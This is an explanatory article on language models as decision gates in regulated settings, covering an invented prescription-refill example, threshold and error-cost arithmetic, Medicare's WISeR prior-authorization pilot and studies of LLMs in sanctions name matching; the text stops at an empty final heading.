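# Language models as gates in regulated decisions: error costs, deterministic checks and human review

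## What it means to place a language model before a regulated decision

A regulated action is one that is lawful only when stated conditions hold. For example, a pharmacist may dispense many medicines only on a valid prescription, a bank may release a payment only if the recipient is not under sanctions, and an agency may end a grant only on grounds that the law allows. Until recently, a person checked the conditions, or a computer program applied fixed rules to structured data. Agencies and companies have now begun to use language models for part of this checking. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and return text, a label or a number. A model is a language-model gate when its output determines, formally or in practice, whether a request is approved, rejected or referred to a person.

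The best-known case is in medicine. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah has waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, an AI service, can renew prescriptions. In October 2026 the state approved three more pilots, which could eventually supply care plans and medications without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Health insurers use AI tools in prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get before a treatment for the insurer to cover it. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes products that determine whether a patient meets the insurer's requirements. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is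 testing AI-assisted prior authorization under the name WISeR. Banks and researchers are testing language models on sanctions screening, and in 2025 US officials used ChatGPT's yes-or-no answers to help choose which humanities grants to end. In drug manufacturing, such uses are mostly still proposals. *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making* (Bechmann and Albrechtsen, 2026) names batch record review and complaint handling as candidates, and notes that some regulators are considering a ban on language models in such decisions.

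### One refill request, step by step

Suppose a woman with high blood pressure writes to an online refill service. She says that she is nearly out of her usual 20 mg lisinopril tablets, and that she has had a dry cough since spring but feels fine. In this invented case, the service may renew a prescription if five conditions hold: the medicine is on a permitted list, the patient lives in the state, a licensed clinician prescribed the medicine within the last twelve months, the dose has not changed, and the patient reports no new symptom that calls for a clinician's assessment. Utah's real pilot looks similar to the patient, but choosing from a menu leaves less to interpret than a free message does. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient confirms where she lives, picks from a list of about 190 medicines and answers a few questions.

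When a patient's message arrives, a language model can identify the type of request, such as a refill, a change of dose or a call for help, and ask follow-up questions. If it misidentifies the type, the request goes through the wrong process before anyone has checked any of the legal conditions.

The next step is to extract the facts from the message: lisinopril, 20 mg, dry cough since spring. Language models are well suited to this work. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026), a computational study of Canadian refugee decisions, relies on them to extract information from legal texts, but states that people must test the results. The cough needs the most care in the refill request because dry cough is a known side effect of lisinopril's drug class. If a model records "no complaints" because the woman wrote that she feels fine, it omits the one fact that the decision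 depends on.

Four of the five legal conditions need no language model once the facts are in the record. Ordinary code can look up the list, compare an address, subtract one date from another, and check the requested dose against the last prescription. The fifth condition, about symptoms, requires judging whether a cough that has lasted for months calls for an assessment. A designer can give that question to a model or reserve it for a clinician.

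The last step is to use the answers to approve the request, refuse it or escalate it to a person. The designer could ask the model one overall question, whether the refill should go through, or ask it several narrow questions and combine the answers with a fixed formula. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) takes the second approach to grading customer-service conversations. No model gave the overall verdict. A conversation passed if the task had ended properly, the score for following the workflow was at least 4 out of 5, and the model under test had not invented any action. A refill service could work the same way, approving only when all five conditions hold and escalating when the cough is in doubt. A model may also write the reply to the patient, which doesn't affect the decision if the outcome is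 already fixed.

A language model can determine the outcome of a case without outputting "approve". If it leaves out a patient's cough when extracting the facts, the program that applies the rules will wrongly renew the prescription, even if its code has no bugs.

### What counts as a gate

*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses the term "automated decision gate" for the point in a program where a model picks from a short list of options and the program carries out its choice, with no person in between. For regulated actions, this definition is too narrow because it leaves out cases where a person formally acts but the model's output has already determined the result. A better test is whether the outcome would routinely change if the model's output were different but the request, the records and the staff stayed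 the same. If it would, the model is a gate, wherever it comes in the sequence.

The test helps to separate gates from drafting assistants, which prepare a text and leave the decision to a person. In *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Pesch (2025) outlines such an assistant for building permits. The applicant files standardised documents, the authority feeds them into the system, the model drafts a complete decision with reasons, and an official checks the draft and then issues it, alters it or writes a different one. If a separate component, such as a rule-based program, determines whether to grant the permit and the model only words the result, the model is not a gate. If the model composes the decision freely, its draft already contains an outcome, and only the official's check can correct it. In Pesch's account, the process saves time because the official assesses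 a proposed decision instead of building one from the file.

A statistical risk score is a formula that combines fields someone has already filled in, such as days since the last refill or number of earlier claims, using weights an analyst has fitted to past cases. It can block a payment as effectively as any language model, and it may be no easier to challenge. Mello and colleagues object that insurers' predictive models offer little information about what drives a particular approval or denial. Unlike a risk score, a language model works on the request as the person wrote it, and its operator poses the question in ordinary words and can reword it in a minute. The woman's cough, which a language model can misread, would have no effect on a risk score with no field for symptoms.

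A safety filter withholds chatbot answers that the company's content policy prohibits, such as instructions for making a poison. A gate can use identical machinery, including the same model, but it enforces conditions set by a legislature or regulator, and when it blocks a prescription refill, it withholds something the patient may have a right to. One product can contain both, and the filter can interfere with the gate. If a filter against medical advice ends the conversation when a patient mentions a cough, the refill request is never checked against the legal conditions, and the filter has acted as a gate for that patient.

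A recommendation that staff always follow is hard to classify. For example, an insurer's model might read each request for a knee scan and mark it either "meets criteria" or "does not appear to meet criteria". Under the insurer's procedures, only a physician can deny a request, and a physician signs every denial. Over a year, the physicians follow every recommendation. The model is formally an assistant, but by the test above it is probably a gate, because a different mark would have led to a different decision.

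Physicians who always agree with a model are probably deferring to it, but physicians who read every file afresh would also always agree with a model that was always right. The difference is how they would have treated a wrong recommendation, which depends on whether they open the file or only a summary, how long they have, and what happens to those who disagree. Mello and colleagues describe such concerns about real insurers. Many plans are legally required to have a medical professional review every denial, but a summary from an AI tool may lead that professional to a conclusion before they review the case, and insurers may be pressing reviewers to stay close to the recommendation. Bechmann and Albrechtsen suggest giving the system and a human assessor the same task on a sample of cases and recording how often they agree. The results would be useful evidence if the assessor does not see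 the model's answer first.

### How a model produces a label or a score

By default, a language model continues a text. To make it classify, a developer supplies a context x, a question q and a set Y of allowed answers, which Laskar and colleagues write as a triplet (x, q, Y). For the refill, x is the patient's message and record, q might be "Does the patient report a new symptom that calls for a clinician's assessment?" and Y might contain "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". The instructions can describe when each answer applies. Without "cannot tell", the model would have to answer "yes" or "no" even when the message is unclear.

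Software can also force the form of the reply. In constrained decoding, the program blocks any continuation that would break the permitted format, so the output is always one of the allowed labels. That label may still be wrong, and Rafe and Das point out that constrained decoding does not produce a calibrated probability. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the actual frequency, so that about nine in ten of the cases it scores at 90% turn out true.

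A developer can ask a language model to write a score from 0 to 100, which is itself generated text, or can read off the probabilities the model assigns to each allowed label. Since September 2026, developers have also been able to use "decision models", which return such probabilities directly and generate no text. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, which accepts yes-or-no questions, choices among given options, and ratings along a described scale (Willison, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, 2026). OpenAI followed with a similar service. Its announcement, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), recommends the service for questions with "bounded answers", such as how to classify an input or where to route a request.

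Willison is uneasy that Jev gives no reasons for a score such as 0.62. An ordinary language model will offer a justification when asked, though nobody can guarantee its accuracy. The lack of reasons is an inconvenience in spam detection, but in public administration a score alone would not meet the legal duty to state grounds. Pesch notes that German administrative procedure requires a statement of grounds with every written administrative act, and that EU law imposes a comparable duty.

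To turn a model's probabilities into an outcome, a system needs a threshold, the score at which it switches from one outcome to another. In the scheme that Rafe and Das study, the program takes the option with the highest probability, c, and accepts it if c is at least the threshold τ; otherwise it escalates to a stronger model or a person. Suppose the model, asked about the cough, returns 0.62 for "no", 0.30 for "yes" and 0.08 for "cannot tell", so that c = 0.62. If an engineer sets τ to 0.5, the program accepts "no" and the refill goes through. If the engineer sets it to 0.9, the same answer goes to a clinician. The threshold can also differ by outcome, such as 0.9 to approve and 0.99 to refuse, or the designer can rule out automatic refusals. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, have noticed people leaving the threshold at the default of 0.50 without checking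 whether it suits the task.

### Rules, standards and the two kinds of error

Four of the refill's conditions are rules. Whoever wrote them weighed the relevant considerations in advance, so applying them only requires checking a fact. A prescription from thirteen months ago fails the twelve-month rule however stable the patient is. The condition about symptoms is a standard, which means that whoever decides the case must weigh the considerations it lists. "Medically necessary", the phrase on which many health insurance decisions depend, is also a standard. No register lists which treatments are necessary for which people, so a reviewer has to consider the patient's condition, the treatments she has already tried, and good practice.

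Pesch gives examples of legal phrases that involve more than their wording shows. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that invokes a "legitimate interest" in using personal data must assess the risks and weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. The German word *Eigentum* (property) covers only tangible objects in the civil code, but in the constitution it also covers rights. The law also often gives officials discretion, so a case can have more than one lawful outcome.

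The distinction between rules and standards is not fixed. An insurer can turn the standard "medically necessary" into a checklist, such as requiring six weeks of physiotherapy before a knee scan. The checklist is easier to apply but will sometimes be wrong for the patient. A rule may also depend on a judgement about facts, such as whether "same as always" means that the dose has not changed.

A false refusal is the refusal or temporary blocking of a request that meets the conditions, and a false approval is the approval of one that does not. The more common terms "false positive" and "false negative" can mislead here because their meaning depends on what the system is designed to detect. In sanctions screening, a false positive is a lawful payment that the system stopped, but in a model that identifies eligible patients, it is an ineligible patient who passed.

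If the condition is a rule, anyone with accurate records can establish whether an error occurred. If it is a standard, the decision has to be compared with the judgement of a competent decision-maker who has all the facts. Two such people may differ, so in a truly borderline case neither approval nor refusal need be false. Escalation takes time, and the delay can amount to a false refusal even though escalating is not in itself an error. This happens if the woman runs out of tablets on Tuesday, and on Thursday a clinician opens her message and finds that her own doctor had already dealt with the cough in June. The false refusal has then lasted two days.

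## What false refusals and false approvals cost

The patient may be harmed by two days without blood pressure tablets or by renewal of a drug that is causing her cough. A service that sets a threshold chooses how much of one harm to accept to avoid the other. When a gate has only two outcomes, a short formula gives the best threshold.

### The two-outcome threshold

Let p be the probability that a request fails the legal conditions, so that the right answer is to refuse it. Let C_FA be the cost of a false approval and C_FR the cost of a false refusal. Approving is a mistake with probability p, which makes its expected cost p × C_FA. Refusing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, which makes its expected cost (1 − p) × C_FR. Approval is the cheaper choice when

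p × C_FA < (1 − p) × C_FR,

and solving for p gives

p < C_FR / (C_FR + C_FA).

If a false refusal costs $500 and a false approval costs $5,000, the gate should refuse a request when its chance of failing the conditions is above 500/5,500, or about 9%. At a 5% chance, approving the request costs $250 on average and refusing it costs $475, so the gate should approve. At 20%, approving costs $1,000 and refusing costs $400, so the gate should refuse, even though four in five such requests meet the conditions.

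The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so errors costing $50 and $500 would give the same 9%. The default threshold of 0.50, which Husain and Saha have seen people leave unchanged, is right only when both errors cost the same.

The formula also needs a calibrated p. Suppose a model puts p at 5% for a group of requests, but 15% of them fail. The gate will approve them all at an average cost of $750 each, whereas refusing them would have cost an average of $425 each. The formula also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing, and it omits the option of paying a person to review the request, which changes the calculation.

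### Why most refusals can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive at a gate and 5% of them fail the conditions. The gate catches 90% of the bad requests and passes 95% of the good ones.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the conditions | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Fails the conditions | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 9,075 | 925 | 10,000 |

The gate gets almost 95% of all requests right, yet 475 of its 925 refusals, or 51%, are wrong. Good requests outnumber bad ones by nineteen to one, so wrongly refusing a small share of the good ones produces more refusals than correctly refusing most of the bad ones. If only 1% of requests were bad, 85% of refusals would be wrong. If 20% were bad, the share would drop to 18%. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote the same accuracy to two agencies even though a far larger share of refusals would be wrong at one than at the other.

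A gate may be worth having even if most of its refusals are wrong. If a false refusal costs $500 and a false approval costs $5,000, the errors in the table cost $487,500, while approving every request would cost $2.5 million. But if a false refusal also costs $5,000, the errors cost $2.625 million and the agency would do better without the gate. The gate breaks even when a false refusal costs about $4,700, and accuracy tests can't show whether the agency's actual cost is above or below that figure.

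### Who bears each cost, and who notices

Insurers or taxpayers pay for most false approvals, though patients can suffer from them too. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), in which the agency that runs Medicare set out its pilot, notes that unnecessary procedures may cause patients avoidable harm. It cites a study that attributed as many as 6,700 premature deaths to treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse. A false refusal burdens the patient first, and then the doctor's staff, who have to argue the case again.

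False refusals are also harder to detect. A false approval leaves a paid claim that an auditor can review years later. After a false refusal, the patient may pay for the treatment herself, accept a different one or give up, and the insurer's file shows only a closed request. The insurer learns of its mistake if she appeals or if someone audits a sample of refusals.

Few patients or providers appeal when a Medicare Advantage insurer denies a prior authorization request. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, must report their decisions on these requests. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, they denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

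Appeals reversed about 81% of the denials they reviewed, but only 11.5% of denials were appealed, so about 9% of all denials were reversed. Nobody retested the other 88.5%. The overall error rate was about 9% if every reversed denial was an error and every other denial was right, or about 81% if the unappealed denials resembled the appealed ones.

There are good reasons to think that the appealed denials differed from the rest. People with strong cases and well-staffed clinics are probably more likely to appeal. A reversal may also mean that the first request lacked a document, as KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out. The patient then met the conditions all along, but the reviewer may have judged the original file correctly. Insurers also have a motive to reverse denials on appeal. If they uphold a denial, the case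 goes to an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would lower the plan's public quality rating, according to KFF's analysis of care after a hospital stay.

A random sample of denials avoids these problems. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department had experts re-examine 250 prior authorization denials from 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage organisations. APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association, reports that the experts judged 13% to be wrong. If that share still held in 2024, insurers wrongly denied more than 500,000 requests that year. The sample is older than the appeal figures, but it represents all denials, not only those appealed.

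Newer overturn rates are also hard to interpret. KFF found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed standard denials in 2025. Centene overturned more than 90% and Kaiser Permanente 40%. Centene may make more mistakes, receive more incomplete requests or concede more readily, and the published percentages don't show which. In a June 2026 report on admissions to skilled nursing facilities, summarised by PALTmed (2026), the inspector general found that patients and providers appealed 18% of denials and insurers overturned 95% of those. Insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all the denials on appeal. AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's worry about "denials that were not appealed".

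### Delay as a separate cost

Error counts don't include delays. If a gate takes six weeks to approve a good request, the table above still counts a correct approval. Delay also affects far more people than refusal does, because every eligible applicant has to wait. If the gate in the example adds three days to each of the 9,500 good requests, and each day costs the applicant $10, the delay costs $285,000 in total, compared with $237,500 for the 475 false refusals at $500 each.

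Some days of delay can do more harm than others. A refill request that arrives ten days before the tablets run out can wait nine days without harm. An average response time can therefore hide harmful delays. KFF found that the median response time for standard requests in 2025 was about one day, but a median is unaffected by how long the slowest cases take. In a KFF poll from July 2025, 24% of insured adults said their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or medicine in the previous two years.

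### WISeR: prior authorization paid for out of savings

Traditional Medicare had rarely required advance approval. Since January 2026, providers in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed it for 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, some knee operations and implanted nerve stimulators. A provider who skips the request faces a review of the claim before Medicare pays. Six technology companies carry out the reviews, and the pilot is due to run through 2031.

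Under CMS's rules, software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. A provider can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a reviewer. The provider can also go ahead with the treatment, submit the claim, and appeal when Medicare denies it.

CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. It multiplies the number of requests that never led to a paid claim by the average past payment for the service, then deducts a percentage for claims that Medicare's older contractors would have denied anyway. The company receives a share of the remainder, up to 20% according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group quoted by Courthouse News. If a provider later wins an appeal, CMS takes back the company's payment for that case.

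EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the programme and has released about 1,000 pages. EFF says two companies alone denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. It says one of them, Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, denied more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the companies are supposed to respond within 72 hours.

According to KFF, traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of its much smaller set of prior authorization requests in 2024. Virtix's much higher rate does not show how many of its denials were wrong. CMS picked services that it considers prone to waste, so a large share of the requests may have been bad. Providers were also new to the paperwork, and a resubmitted request may count more than once.

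Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems with their work, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that "459 cases are awaiting a decision letter", some of them 23 days old. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer, in Ohio, had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its pay. CMS complained to Virtix that some decision letters were blank or unfinished, and that the company's "denial patterns" cast doubt on its compliance with the programme's guidance. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter attributed its problems to a late, compressed start.

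Accounts of the delays in Washington conflict. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* reports that the company's average turnaround fell from 8.97 days in the first weeks to 0.51 days by week 11. But the University of Washington's medical system reported average waits of 15 to 20 days in April, according to *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a critical report from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell. At most three days of the gap arise because Virtix counts only the time to its decision, after which Medicare's regional contractor takes another 48 to 72 hours to issue the tracking number that a claim needs. By September, CMS had required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

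The Cantwell report also describes Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his injection on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house. In a table of final outcomes, his case would count as a correct approval. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, spent ten hours on the road for an injection he had been getting every quarter for years, because on his first trip the clinic told him that he now needed approval.

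### How an operator's pay can shift the threshold

Errors may cost the company that runs a gate more or less than they cost the patient or the taxpayer. Suppose a WISeR contractor keeps 20% of the savings on a $1,000 injection, which is $200, and patients get one in ten false refusals reversed. The contractor earns $200 from a correct refusal, an average of $180 from a false refusal, and nothing from an approval. With these figures, it would profit most by setting the threshold for refusal at zero and refusing every request.

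Taking the fee back after a successful appeal cannot fix this. Even if every wrongly refused patient appealed and won, the contractor would earn nothing from a false refusal, the same as it earns from an approval. It would have a financial reason to approve good requests only if false refusals cost it money. To bring the contractor to the 9% threshold derived above, CMS would have to add a $200 penalty for each false refusal, equal to the whole fee. The contractor would then lose $20 on an average false refusal and forgo $200 on each false approval, and 20/220 is about 9%.

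CMS audits decisions, pays a company less for a poor quality score, and can demand corrective action or end the contract. EFF found in the released reporting guide that low quality scores cut payments by only 5–10%. Because CMS calculates the score once a year over many measures, one additional false refusal would probably change it very little. The clinician requirement does give the company a reason to avoid refusals, since each one uses a professional's time and an automatic approval does not.

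This arithmetic gives companies a reason to refuse requests, but the pilot offers little evidence on whether they acted on it. Virtix's denials fit that pattern. Innovaccer did the opposite at first. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the missing functions were ready, which earned it nothing on those requests. A random audit of refusals could show whether companies were responding to the incentive. In a June letter released by the office of Rep. DelBene (2026), a group of House members asked CMS when it would publish its first audit, along with the appeal and overturn rates.

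The incentive can operate even where software cannot refuse requests, because a company can set it to approve only the clearest ones and send the rest to clinicians, who can refuse them. How often those clinicians correct the software is a separate empirical question.

Traditional Medicare also creates a financial incentive, which CMS wanted to counter, because paying providers for each service encourages them to supply more. AcademyHealth and Yaver (2026) acknowledge this in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, although they oppose the pilot. Providers faced almost no advance check before WISeR, which introduced one but gave the checker a financial interest in refusing.

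### How much of this was AI?

It is not publicly known whether any of the six companies uses a language model to judge requests. CMS asked applicants for "artificial intelligence, machine learning, algorithmic decision logic, etc.", which could mean a language model, a scoring formula or a set of coded rules. EFF has obtained the winning companies' applications but still writes that little is known about how their algorithms work or what data they were trained on. Virtix says only that its AI can approve requests but not deny them. WISeR is therefore good evidence about pay, delay and oversight, but very weak evidence about how accurately language models decide.

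Many of the documented failures had nothing to do with AI. Ohio's portal opened late. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Arizona providers with approval from Zyter did not get paid because of a billing mismatch. CGS, Medicare's regional contractor for Ohio, warns providers in *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* against using one of its letters as a cover sheet, because Innovaccer cannot match the letter to a claim and the claim may then fail for missing records. Virtix blamed its early delays on an unexpectedly high number of requests, The Spokesman-Review reported. Virtix's portal also let only the employee who had submitted a request see its progress, so a case could stall when that person was away.

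A refusal over a cover sheet harms a patient in pain as much as one caused by a faulty model, so an agency that compares a proposed gate with its existing process should count both kinds. Virtix's high denial rate could be due to the software, the clinicians, the coverage rules or incomplete requests, and the published records do not show which.

### The case for the pilot, and the response in Washington

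CMS argues that false approvals waste a lot of money. It cites estimates that about 25% of US health spending is wasteful and that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. It notes that after Medicare began requiring prior authorization for a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein ablation, its half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. It also points to an evaluation of Medicare's prior authorization requirement for repeated non-emergency ambulance rides, which found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

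The ambulance result is the stronger of the two because the evaluation looked for harm, whereas spending falls whether refusals are right or wrong. However, Medicare's regional contractors normally handle such requests, and CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. The evidence supports prior authorization under that arrangement, but it doesn't show what happens when reviewers keep part of the savings.

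That difference in pay mattered to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In May 2026, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect. The regional contractors still formally approve or deny claims, but they must follow the technology companies' decisions, so GAO found that the notice had in effect given those companies the authority to decide claims. It added that the new review technology and the companies' pay could affect which claims succeed. The health department replied that the notice was only guidance and left Medicare's coverage rules unchanged. GAO rejected both arguments, but it was assessing what the pilot could do and said that its actual effects were unclear.

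Congress has not stopped the pilot. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for it. *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) linked that step to complaints about delayed care. In July the Senate defeated a repeal resolution on a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*), which Hanson gives as 46 to 50. The House bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so the next spending bill gives opponents another chance to stop it.

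### Can these costs go on one scale?

The threshold formula measures a wasted payment and seven weeks of pain in the same unit. Many people would object that one can't be converted into the other, because money and health are different kinds of thing and the person who loses is seldom the person who gains. Michael Edgerly got nothing in return for whatever Medicare saved on other people's injections. The objectors may add that if the law entitles someone to a benefit, the amount others would save by withholding it is irrelevant.

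Any gate with a threshold implies a ratio between the costs of its two errors. If the gate refuses whenever p, the probability that approval would be wrong, exceeds t, its operator is acting as if C_FA / C_FR = (1 − t) / t, where C_FA and C_FR are the costs of a false approval and a false refusal. A threshold of 50% treats the two errors as equally bad. A threshold of 9% treats a false approval as about ten times as bad as a false refusal, and a threshold of 1% treats it as 99 times as bad. A designer who doesn't state this ratio still sets it by choosing a threshold, or leaves it to whoever chose the software's default.

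I think this reply works against a designer who claims to have avoided the comparison, but it doesn't show that the implied ratio is right. The ratio only describes how a gate behaves. In WISeR, nobody may have chosen it, and it may have resulted from the payment terms, the staffing and a rushed launch. Some rights also don't work like costs. An agency may owe a refused applicant its reasons and a chance to answer them even when the refusal is correct, and it can't meet that duty by setting a threshold.

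Designers can respect such claims outside the formula by forbidding software to refuse at all, as CMS did, or by keeping some decisions away from the gate. CMS tried to leave out services for which a delay would endanger patients, but EFF found that a planning document from June 2025 lists air ambulance transport, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. A false refusal of one of these could do far more harm than a false refusal of an elective injection, so a threshold that suits the present list would be too strict for the longer one.

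Where a trade-off is legitimate, people need not agree on exactly how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose one official thinks a false approval is five times as bad as a false refusal, and another thinks it is twenty times as bad. The first would refuse a request when the chance that approving it would be a mistake is above about 17%, and the second when it is above about 5%. They would disagree only about requests between those two thresholds.

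## Why a language model may read requests better than fixed rules

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a service has to judge better which requests meet the conditions, and the main argument for a language model is that it reads requests better than the software it would replace. The argument assumes that requests are full of abbreviations, misspellings and names transliterated from other alphabets, and that language models misread such text less often than fixed matching rules do. It also assumes that a gate that misreads less can reduce both false refusals and false approvals.

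Sanctions screening is a good test of this argument because companies have long used fixed rules for it and each decision is either right or wrong. A bank compares its customers and payees with official lists of people and organisations that it must not deal with. Stopping a lawful customer is a false refusal, and missing a listed one is a false approval.

Fixed rules can miss a match because of small differences in spelling. In 2015 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added a Slovenian software company called SIS d.o.o. to its sanctions list. The suffix is the local equivalent of "Ltd". Apple had the company on file as "SIS DOO", and its screening tool failed to match the two names. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019*, Apple went on dealing with SIS's apps for more than two years and later paid $466,912 to settle the case.

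Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested financial firms' systems with names from the UK sanctions list. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90% of alerts identified the right party when the names matched exactly, and 75% when the spelling varied slightly. Some systems skipped one-word names by default, and in others a title before a name lowered the score too much to raise an alert.

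Apple later reconfigured its tool to handle capital letters and national company suffixes. A fair test of a language model must therefore compare it with corrected rules.

### How fuzzy matching compares two names

The usual fix is fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are instead of requiring them to be identical. Its simplest form, edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) pairs "NPC International" with "NVC International", a different company. The names differ only in one letter, so the distance is 1. Each is 17 characters long, so their similarity is 1 − 1/17, or about 94%.

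"N.P.C. Int'l" and "NPC International" are the same company, but turning the second name into the first takes 12 edits (three insertions, eight deletions and one substitution), so their similarity is only 29%. Any threshold low enough to catch this match will also flag false matches.

Cleaning the text first solves half of this problem. A program can remove punctuation and expand common abbreviations, so that "N.P.C. Int'l" becomes "npc international" and matches perfectly, but "NVC International", a different name, still scores 94%.

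### The Federal Reserve staff study

Allen and Hatfield of the Federal Reserve Board tested whether language models could tell such pairs apart. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists and paired each of these 689 strings with four others: an identical copy, a variant with the same meaning, a near miss with a different meaning, and an unrelated string. They used GPT-4o to help write the variants and near misses in small batches, which they reviewed. This gave 2,756 comparisons for each model.

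The researchers chose a larger and a smaller model from each of the Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova families. Each model scored every pair from 0 to 100, where 100 meant a certain match. The researchers then counted matches at several thresholds between 80 and 95.

On average, the larger models produced 92% fewer false positives and 11% more correct detections than the best fuzzy method. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives, with the same gain in correct detections.

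The gain in detection depends heavily on how well someone has prepared the rules. It was 40% against the average fuzzy method on raw text, but fell to about 17% after the researchers cleaned the text using 17 replacements for names and 37 for addresses. It fell to 11% against a method that chooses among several fuzzy algorithms. A programmer with a list of abbreviations could therefore have caught much of what the models caught. The reduction in false positives barely changed, because no such list shows that Via Lorenzo Rocci and Via Lorenzo Ricci are different streets.

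With fuzzy matching, raising the threshold removed false positives but lost many true matches. The models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so the same change made little difference. But if a model wrongly scores a true match near 0, an operator cannot recover it by lowering the threshold a little.

The models were more than 10,000 times slower than the fuzzy algorithms. The larger models took about three minutes on average to make 400 comparisons, while the fuzzy algorithms took seven milliseconds.

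### Giving the model only the close cases

To save time, Allen and Hatfield propose a cascade in which faster methods handle the clear cases and a language model handles the rest. If the two strings are identical, the program returns a score of 100. Otherwise it calculates a fuzzy score and returns 0 if that score is below 45 or 100 if it is above 98. Only pairs that score between these bounds, such as NPC and NVC, go to the language model.

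The cascade cut the larger models' average runtime by 45%, from 180 seconds to 99, with no loss of accuracy. Using only the fastest of the larger models cut it to 49 seconds. However, the researchers chose the bounds using results from their own test data, so the bounds may work less well on new data. The time saved also depends on the mix of cases, and a live system with many more obvious non-matches could save more.

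In a cascade, the model cannot correct the rejection of a true match whose fuzzy score falls below the lower bound, because the program never passes that match to it. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) measured a loss of this kind with a fuzzy filter that raised alerts at a score of 85. The filter found every listed person whose name matched exactly, but only 69% of those whose Arabic names had a Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding a method that compares names by their numerical representations in a language model raised that share to 74%.

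### From test pairs to a live system

The Federal Reserve test used cleaner data than real screening does. GPT-4o generated the variations, which may be easier for another language model to recognise than the misspellings and deliberate disguises that banks encounter. The strings came from ten countries whose main languages use the Latin alphabet, whereas Allen and Hatfield note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common languages of origin on the US lists. The test also left out personal names, many of which are phonetic transliterations.

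Each model compared only two strings at a time. A live system searches a whole list, so small error rates add up. If a system wrongly matched one pair in a thousand, a customer compared with 10,000 entries would set off ten false alerts.

Half of the test pairs were true matches, but in Britain 95% of the firms that screen customers told the FCA they had found no true matches since 2022. When true matches are that rare, a 92% cut would save most of the work of checking alerts, but nearly every remaining alert would still be false.

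Newer models have replaced those in the study, but they are not always better at this task. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of models on real records from OpenSanctions, a database that combines public sanctions lists and other watchlists. Claude Opus 4.5 missed true matches in 6.1% of the test pairs, while the much older GPT-4o missed them in 0.7%.

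### Do both errors really fall together?

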